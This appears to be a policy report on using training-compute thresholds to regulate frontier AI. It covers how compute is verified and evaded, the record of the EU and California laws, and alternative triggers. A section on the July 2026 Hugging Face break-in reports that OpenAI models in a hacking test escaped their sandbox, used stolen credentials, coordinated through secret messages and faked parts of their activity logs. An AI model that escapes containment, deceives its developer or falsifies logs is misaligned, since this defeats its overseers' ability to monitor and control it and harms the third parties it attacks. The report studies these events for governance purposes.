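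Inspectors choose chips at random from an international directory that records who owns each one. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes stored on it. For every hash, the developer must produce a training transcript that leads to parameters matching that hash, and the two sides check the transcript by replaying it on computers that both trust. A genuine transcript also shows how many operations the run used.

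If a share f of the chips hold evidence of a hidden run and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

When 1 percent of the chips hold evidence, 300 samples have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, chance of including at least one of them. At that share, 300 samples are enough whether the owner has 30,000 chips or 3 million. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so inspectors need more samples. A run of 10^25 operations needs about 3,900 H100s for 30 days at top speed, and about 95 percent of them would save at least one snapshot in that time. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, the share holding evidence (f) is 3.7 percent, and inspectors need about 80 samples for a 95 percent chance. If it owns a million, they need about 820.

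Shavit assumed a global stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and calculated that a 90 percent chance of finding a training run of about 10^25 operations would require 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A larger stock of chips would need proportionally more inspectors.

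The scheme can miss runs just above the threshold. A snapshot from the first 10^25 operations of a run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the threshold. To catch smaller violations, inspectors can plan for runs half as large, which doubles the number of inspections. The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise evidence when they see it. If forged transcripts fooled them half the time, 300 samples would have only a 78 percent chance of detecting a run that left evidence on 1 percent of the chips.

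Exemptions could be a bigger problem than either of these. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for the built-in software to identify which work it should record. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt. If a developer with a million H100s could exempt 2 percent of them, those 20,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in about two weeks at 40 percent utilisation. Inspectors might repeatedly sample the remaining 980,000 chips and find no evidence of this work.

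### Chips nobody declared

A developer could pass all of these checks and still train its largest model at a site unknown to the verifier. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, but there are tens of thousands of data centres, and those with AI chips look much like the rest. A search could work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered, but even then they consider it less reliable than tracking chips.

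Tracking chips would start with a register of every chip's owner and location. Inspectors would visit the declared sites and count the chips, and cameras and guards would make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that governments could set up the register and begin counting within a year, if they had the political will. New chips are easy to register at the factory, but millions of older ones were already in use, with no central record of them.

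A small gap in the register could matter. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. A register that was 99.9 percent complete for that year would be missing about 4,000 of them. If those were all H100s running at 40 percent utilisation, they could perform 10^25 operations in ten weeks, though 10^26 would take about two years.

Chips could also report where they are. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away. The method reveals only a rough area, and it fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because another computer near the server could then answer for it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method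 is two to four years away.

Baker and colleagues also propose tracking chips from factory to destruction and using servers that refuse to do unapproved work wherever they are. They treat satellite pictures and financial audits as supplements, since a determined state could build data centres underground or even underwater. If it built underwater, the few companies that know how to do so would learn about the project, and some of their employees might report it.

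People are probably the most readily available source of evidence about hidden sites. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini names 1,254, not counting the people who built the data centres. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation, while the technical methods will probably remain possible to evade until researchers solve several hard problems. They are less sure how well whistleblowing and interviews would work against a state that used a small, closely watched team. Such a team will become easier to assemble as AI takes over more of the engineering.

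Cankaya's design assumes a site that both sides know about and offers no method for finding others. It also leaves accounting for all the capacity at known sites to research that others have yet to publish. Cankaya wants hardware that governments could install at a known site in weeks or months, mostly from parts already on sale. Some components still don't exist, including a fixed-circuit device that strips hidden messages out of network traffic.

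### Cheaper models and scattered training

All of these methods get weaker as developers learn to do more with less compute. Suppose better training methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model that once took 4 × 10^26 operations would take 5 × 10^25, which fits into the unexplained 5 percent of the example site. Legislators could lower the threshold to match, but a run one-eighth the size leaves evidence on one-eighth as many chips, so inspectors would need about eight times as many samples. Many important models are already below the American threshold, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models confirmed. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't hold back a fixed level of ability forever. They see its purpose as monitoring the most advanced models while society prepares for weaker developers to catch up.

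Spreading a run over many sites could also hide it. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each have as many chips as the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples and could together reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days at the same utilisation. Each would perform only 5 × 10^24, which is below every threshold now in law. A verifier that exempted small sites, or checked each one separately, would miss the run. Links between distant sites are slower than those inside a cluster, so today's commercial runs mostly avoid them, but a government trying to hide a run might accept the delay. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from their combined stock of chips, which takes far more inspections.

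Scher and Thiergart propose using slow links to hinder large training runs. Inspectors would divide chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. In a typical training run, groups have to exchange updates for the whole model. For a model with 500 billion parameters, one update at two bytes per parameter is a terabyte. A link of 400 kilobytes per second could carry 100,000 tokens per second, which is plenty for answering users, but it would take 29 days to send one update.

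The slow link requires no access to anyone's code and uses equipment close to what data centres already use. It would hinder legitimate services that produce images or video, and new training methods that exchange much less data could defeat it. A group could also spend months writing synthetic data for a model being trained elsewhere, since only text would have to cross the link. European rules would count the operations used to write that data toward the other model's total, but the slow link would not prevent them.

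### Regulators at home and rivals abroad

A domestic regulator doesn't need most of this technology. It can require developers to list every chip they own or rent, ask chip makers and compute providers to confirm the numbers, and treat a refusal as a violation. It can usually trust the chip maker, because Nvidia has little reason to help a customer lie about a training run. If the regulator trusts the chip maker, the counters and keys already in the chips may be good enough. Google is an exception, since it designs its own AI chips and trains its own models on them.

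The domestic regulator's main difficulty is precision. In the table of site sizes, an audit that accounts for 95 percent of the work is enough for California's threshold at a site with a capacity of 10^27 operations, at least for models trained from scratch, but not at a site ten times larger. Better utilisation records would help the regulator more than tamper-proof boxes.

Rival states have to assume that the chip maker, the data-centre operator and the government are working together. Cankaya cites researchers who planted a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. This left the chip's layout unchanged and made the flaw nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with very simple devices. In Cankaya's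 design, each side therefore brings its own computers, and a result is released only when the computers agree. The only parts that both sides must trust are simple ones they can inspect, such as the fused glass fibres that split a light signal in two.

Rivals would probably also want to know more than a compute total. Cankaya argues that a model's total training operations reveal too little about covert development, and wants evidence that can identify each piece of work separately. Such evidence could be used to check many more rules than a compute threshold, but collecting it is why the design needs so much equipment.

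The chance of detection needed to deter cheating also depends on who is being checked. A 50 percent chance of getting caught may deter a company that faces a large fine and has little to gain, but it may not deter a government that expects a decisive military advantage, particularly if it can blame the evidence on a fault. A hash can fail to match because someone cheated or because a stray particle flipped a bit in memory, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

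The European Commission can fine an American developer and demand its documents, but it has no obvious way to send inspectors into a data centre in Texas. To check that the developer had left out no training runs, it would need help from American authorities or signed chip records that it could verify from Brussels.

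## What compute thresholds have caught and missed in use

Even if a regulator counted a model's training operations perfectly, its threshold could still pick out the wrong models. Two thresholds have been in use long enough to check. Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations has applied since August 2025, though the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. California's threshold of 10^26 has applied since January 2026. The record is short and much of it is confidential, but it includes one serious incident. A California bill would now lower the state's threshold to Europe's level.

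### Europe's threshold

Nobody outside the Commission can say exactly how many models exceed 10^25 operations. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 that probably did and 22 that might. The number has almost certainly grown, because a fixed threshold catches more models as compute gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The second range may be too high, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26.

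Developers send their notifications to the Commission, and the AI Act doesn't require anyone to publish them. It does require the Commission to publish a current list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list would show which models the rules cover, but it needn't include their compute or how close other models came to the threshold. There seems to be no public count of notifications yet, so outsiders can't compare Epoch AI's 33 models with the number developers reported.

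The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, and how many businesses and consumers use the model. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment six months later, if it has new reasons.

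DeepSeek-V3 is the kind of model this power is for. It took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of the threshold, yet it competed with the best American models of its time. The Commission could designate such a model because of its test results and popularity, but only after the model existed and somebody had tested it. Designation therefore doesn't provide the early warning that makes compute attractive. There is no public sign that the Commission has designated any model this way.

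The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. It has not done so, despite the pressure for a new threshold that Bertuzzi reported in April 2026.

### California's first year

SB 53 uses a compute test to decide which developers it covers and a revenue test to decide which of them have heavier duties. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, "any frontier model developer" must report incidents, and the revenue limit applies to the separate category of large developers. Legislators raised that limit from $100 million to $500 million while considering the bill. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, conflates the two tests when it describes the law as applying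 to developers with more than $500 million in revenue whose models exceed 10^26 operations.

Three invented companies show how the tests interact.

| Largest model (operations) | Revenue last year | Must report incidents and publish transparency reports | Must publish a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | Yes | No |
| 2 × 10^26 | $5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 9 × 10^25 | $5 billion | No | No |

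A company covered by SB 53 may have many models that the law doesn't cover. Suppose a developer has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and five with 7 × 10^25. The company is a frontier developer, but only the first model is a frontier model, so the law requires a transparency report only for that model. Anthropic may be in roughly this position, if its largest models are above 10^26 operations and the rest are not. It publishes safety reports on smaller models anyway, but SB 53 would not require it to continue.

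The number of models the law covered in 2026 is not publicly known. Just after the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) put only a few models above 10^26. It noted that the threshold would miss DeepSeek's latest models, even though tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far easier to hijack or to talk out of their safety rules than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That weakness matters, but the harm from misusing a model is limited by what the model can do. The tests are therefore better evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were poor than that its models belonged in the most dangerous class.

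Legislators don't seem to know the number either. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met SB 53's "thresholds" when it passed, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. If she meant compute, Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4 suggests that xAI had already met the threshold, since it released that model two months before the law passed. SB 53 doesn't require companies to file their compute figures, which would have settled the question.

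### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the first big test of both laws. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models were working in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetches software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service, reached a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They broke in partly with stolen credentials. The California Assembly paper quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

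OpenAI disclosed the incident, though California's law didn't require it to. At the August hearing, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Officials and reporters have attributed this to the type of incident, not to the 10^26 compute threshold.

SB 53 recognises four types of critical safety incident:

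- Someone steals or tampers with a frontier model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

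The break-in injured nobody, and nothing published suggests damage near $1 billion, so deception is the only plausible fit. Mission Local reports that outside investigators found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. However, the law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which KQED reads as covering OpenAI's test. That is disputable, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking, and the agents' deception of OpenAI was a side effect. Even without the exclusion, somebody would have to show that the deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe, and the state's emergency office evidently didn't think the incident qualified.

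On these explanations, OpenAI would still have had nothing to report if the legislature had lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 but kept the same definition of an incident. The threshold might also have prevented reporting, but the public accounts don't give the training compute of the models involved. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the break-in. SB 1047 also had a threshold of 10^26, so the broader coverage he describes must come from another part of the bill.

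The proposals that followed mostly address the same gap. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, a close description of the break-in. In November, the state government published its own recommendations in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, lists wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and emergency shutdown powers among them. The press release doesn't mention the compute threshold.

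Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the break-in was reportable under the Act, and notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about it. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The 10^25 threshold worked as intended here, as one way of deciding which developers owe reports, and a broader definition of an incident brought the break-in within the reporting rules.

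Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable in Europe. The Act was written mainly for models on the market, and the July break-in was easier to bring under it because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. If a break-in involved only unreleased models, it would be unclear whether the Act covers them, however many operations their training took.

### Lowering the American threshold

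On 7 December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower SB 53's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. Anthropic had argued for a 10^25 threshold since June. The bill would also require developers to assess severe threats before they use a model internally, and would let the emergency office suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, notes that it would add self-improving AI to the list of catastrophic risks. The Assembly speaker is a co-author, the state attorney general is a sponsor, and several OpenAI employees have supported the bill as individuals.

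Estimates from the last few years give an idea of what the change would do to the law's reach.

| Model | Year | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Barely | No |
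| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

The law would cover a new model built like GPT-4, though such a model would be far weaker than today's best. It would also cover one like Mistral Large, from a French start-up, but still not one like DeepSeek-V3. The models most worth adding are the recent Claude models below 10^26 FLOP, which are much more capable than GPT-4 and might have used several times 10^25. They are missing from the table because nobody has published their training compute.

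David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected to a 10^25 threshold on 30 November, a week before AB 1 appeared. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about a hundred times too low, because leading models use about 10^27 operations, and would burden smaller companies and independent developers. He also argued that the rules might strengthen the position of the largest laboratories, which could absorb the costs more easily than their rivals.

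Anthropic's disclosure four days later seems to weaken the comparison with leading models. If most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations, they differ from the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. The largest run known to Epoch AI in July 2026 was fifty times the threshold, and there may be larger ones by now. But a law targeted only at runs of 10^27 operations would miss most of the models one leading company released this year.

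Sacks has a better point about small companies, because the compute threshold applies to some of them. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which is too much for a hobbyist but affordable for a well-funded start-up. If operations per dollar keep doubling every 2.1 years, the same run will cost about $7 million by early 2029.

How much the law would burden such a start-up depends mostly on the revenue test. Newsweek reports that the state's evaluators would oversee "large frontier developers", which under SB 53 means companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If AB 1 keeps that figure, a start-up that spent $14 million on a training run would have the lighter duties and no resident evaluator. Independent developers who adapt someone else's open model would probably be outside the law, because only their own computing counts toward frontier developer status, and fine-tuning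 takes a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations.

Sacks's objection fits European law better. The AI Act applies its rules on systemic risk to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, whatever its revenue, so a start-up like Mistral has the same basic duties as Google. The start-up can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, but preparing that case costs money too.

The argument over 10^25 is partly about what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to follow the leading models should rise as they grow, but one meant to catch every model above some level of danger should fall, because better methods let developers reach that level with less compute. Suppose the compute used in leading runs quadruples each year, while the compute needed for a given ability halves each year. If both thresholds started at 10^26, after two years the first would be 1.6 × 10^27 and the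 second 2.5 × 10^25, a 64-fold difference.

Sacks judges the threshold against the leading models, while AB 1 makes more sense as an attempt to track risk. California's legislature has already recognised the second aim, writing in SB 53 that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation may then be needed (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The annual reviews that begin in 2027 could recommend moving the threshold in either direction. The Carnegie Endowment expects them to consider whether more efficient training has made models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations risky.

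### The case against compute as a proxy

Critics of compute thresholds argue that the number of operations used to train a model is an increasingly poor guide to what the model can do. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. A fixed threshold will therefore become outdated, she argued, and governments that rely on it will probably fail to reduce the risk.

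One of her examples compares two open language models. Falcon 180B, from the United Arab Emirates, came out in September 2023, and Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed it when it was released seven months later. Falcon had 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Llama had 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23. A threshold between those two figures would have covered Falcon but not Llama, the better model. Both figures are well below any threshold now in law, but the same reversal can happen at larger sizes.

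Better data and methods explain much of that difference. Post-training can widen it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but very different abilities. European and Californian law count an operation in reinforcement learning the same as one in pre-training. If a developer gets more ability from an operation in reinforcement learning than from one in pre-training, moving compute there makes the model more capable without bringing it closer to the threshold.

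Hooker also pointed out that training totals leave out the compute used to run a model. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain cyberattack in 5 percent of its attempts. If an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. For a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 100,000 tokens per attempt, the 50 attempts take about 10^18 operations. That is a ten-millionth of the European threshold, so counting them would barely change the model's total.

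The number of agents in the Hugging Face break-in and the lack of safeguards made the attack more dangerous, but neither affected the models' training compute. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found the message board that they used to coordinate, and that 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had turned off the models' safeguards.

Governor Newsom used a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations but imposes fewer duties. The lighter requirements make the two decisions more consistent, since a poor proxy does less damage when it triggers a transparency report than when it triggers an audit and a shutdown switch.

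Anthropic's disclosure may be the best evidence for the critics so far. Anthropic is one of the world's leading developers, and most of the highly capable models it released in 2026 were under the threshold that three American states have adopted to identify frontier models. The laws were written for models like these, unlike the two small models in Hooker's example, which no regulator would have worried about.

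### Why a rough filter may still be worth having

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. Regulators still have to choose which models to examine, and compute only needs to be a better guide than the alternatives available at the time. Suppose developers plan 200 models in a year, six of them will turn out to be dangerous, and there are enough testers for 20. Testing 20 at random would find 0.6 dangerous models on average. If the 20 largest training runs include four of the six, testing those would miss two dangerous models but still find nearly seven times as many as random testing.

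Hooker's examples are weaker evidence against this use because they compare models from different times, when developers had different methods. A regulator choosing among models to be trained in the same half-year is comparing companies with more similar methods, so the larger run is more likely to produce the more capable model. The relationship between compute and capability still varies, especially when one company has a technique that others lack, but it doesn't have to hold for a decade if the regulator updates the threshold.

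A filter that leads only to light checks should be set low, because a false alarm does little harm and a miss may do a lot, though supporters of the filter argument don't always accept this. At 10^26, most of Anthropic's recent models trigger no model-specific duty in California, which makes that threshold hard to defend as an initial filter. A threshold of 10^25 that required a brief notification, followed by a decision about testing, would be closer to what Heim and Koessler proposed. It would also answer much of Sacks's objection, since the heavier duties would apply only after somebody had looked at the model.

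In Europe, regulators could still cover the two dangerous models that the filter missed in the example by designating them. California's SB 53 has no equivalent, so an official there who learns that a model below the threshold is dangerous has to use other laws or wait for the legislature to act. This gap matters more than exactly where the threshold is set, because no single threshold will catch efficient models like DeepSeek-V3 without also catching hundreds of harmless ones.

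### Keeping the number up to date

Hooker recommended that governments that insist on using compute should choose a threshold that moves with the field, and combine it with other measures of risk. One option is to define the threshold relative to other models. Kumar and Manning looked at a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was that it would catch 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number caught by a fixed threshold would grow every year.

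A relative threshold suits regulators with a fixed number of staff, but it is harder to know in advance. A developer planning a run of 6 × 10^25 operations would have to know whether any rival was about to finish a run above 6 × 10^26. Outsiders would need reliable figures for both the model they are checking and the largest run, which may be secret. Grok 4's training run was the largest known to Epoch AI in July 2026, but one unannounced run of 2 × 10^27 operations would have raised such a threshold from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

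A regulator can avoid most of this by announcing a fixed threshold once a year. It could collect the previous year's compute totals from developers in confidence, set the threshold for the next year's runs, and give companies a few months' notice so that they know before training whether they are covered. California's annual review could work this way if the state collected compute totals and the legislature acted quickly on the recommendations.

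A threshold is also easier to enforce when few models fall near it. Erben and colleagues found in their study for the Joint Research Centre that the two standard estimates of a model's compute often disagree, so a threshold with many models near it will produce many disputes that neither estimate can settle. If last year's models clustered around 3 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a threshold of 8 × 10^25 would be much easier to apply than one of 3 × 10^25. But some developers will plan their next models to fall just below the threshold.

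### Triggers based on the company

If a model's compute is such a poor guide to its risk, the law could regulate the company instead. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They suggest covering companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. Financial regulation works in a similar way, since supervisors oversee a bank as a whole instead of waiting for each new loan. A company-based law can cover internal use, security and research practices without regulators having to identify which model is responsible for a risk.

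Research spending works well as an early trigger because a company knows its budget before it trains the year's models. A regulator can therefore put the company under supervision before any of those models exists. The trigger also doesn't depend on the plan for any one model, so an unexpected extension of reinforcement learning doesn't affect it.

Spending on AI research is also usually easier to verify than training compute. Accountants already audit company spending, and a company that spends $8 billion on AI research can't plausibly report less than $1 billion. But "AI research" isn't a standard line in a company's accounts. A business near the limit could classify some of its chips as equipment for serving customers, and a conglomerate like Google would have to separate AI research from everything else it does. A private company in China may have no audited accounts that a Californian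 official could obtain. These problems hardly matter for a company well above the spending limit, whereas under a compute threshold even a rich company can always have a model close to the limit.

Revenue is even easier to check, but less closely tied to the danger a model poses. A start-up with no revenue could raise $2 billion and spend half of it on chips. SB 53's heavier duties wouldn't apply to it even if it had trained the largest model in the world, but a trigger based on research spending would catch it. The number of employees would be a worse measure than revenue or research spending, since small teams can train very capable models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts whom Newsom convened after his veto, advised against general measures of company size for similar reasons. It considered compute the most attractive cost-based threshold, but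 best combined with other thresholds.

Other states have tried spending limits. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and instead applies to companies that spend at least $100 million a year and have at least one model that cost $5 million or more. At the prices used earlier, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly what DeepSeek-V3 took. The bill could therefore cover an efficient model that every compute threshold misses, if its developer spent enough in total. An early version of New York's law also used a $5 million limit, for models distilled from a larger one that the law already covered. That would have caught a distilled model that took few operations to train, but only if someone could show which model it was distilled from.

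Company-based triggers miss dangerous models from small companies, and they don't help a regulator decide which of a large company's dozens of models to test first. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the greatest and least familiar risks will come from a few very large developers. That is plausible while new abilities first appear in expensive models, but less so as methods spread and the same abilities get cheaper.

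### Capability tests and combined triggers

Capability tests most directly measure what lawmakers care about. A law could apply when a model can carry out a serious cyberattack or help an amateur make a biological weapon. But the result comes only after training, and an outside verifier needs access to the model to repeat the test. A model can also fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts. A model with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt would fail ten in a row about 60 percent of the time.

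Test results for an existing model can still give early warning about the next one. If tests find a dangerous capability in a developer's current model, the law could cover any later model that the developer plans to train with at least as much compute. The developer would know before training that the new model was covered, and the regulator would already have the test results. A newcomer would have no earlier model to test, so the law would need a compute or spending trigger to cover its first one.

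The table compares these triggers by the same standards.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | What a verifier needs | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, if the plan holds | Chip records and the developer's files | Efficient models |
| Last year's revenue | Before training | Audited accounts | Rich start-ups with few customers |
| AI research spending | Before training, from the budget | Accounts and a definition of AI research | Cheap models from small companies |
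| Capability tests | After a working model exists | Access to the model | Abilities that the testers don't bring out |
| Previous model's test results | Before training | The old results and the new plan | Newcomers |

Combining triggers can widen a law or narrow it, depending on whether one test is enough or all must be met. SB 53's heavier duties require both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so a company that fails either test is exempt from them. Europe's rules apply if a model passes 10^25 operations or receives a designation. Requiring every test reduces the work for small companies but misses more dangerous models than requiring any one of them.

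In the combined test that Lifland and colleagues describe for SB 27, research spending almost entirely determines which companies are covered. In SB 53, compute mostly determines whether the leading developers are covered, because they are far above the revenue limit and some of their best models are near or below the 10^26 threshold. Compute is also harder to check than revenue. Ziosi lists the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

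The state could keep early notice and avoid many of these disputes by using different triggers for different duties. It could use research spending to determine which companies must have security plans, auditors and a channel for reporting incidents. It could require notice before training for models with planned compute above 10^25 operations, and use capability tests to determine which models need stronger safeguards before anyone uses them. A small company with a model above 10^25 would only have to give notice, unless the tests found something dangerous. For the Hugging Face break-in, the reporting duty would have applied to OpenAI as a company, so nobody would have had to work out how much compute went into each model involved.
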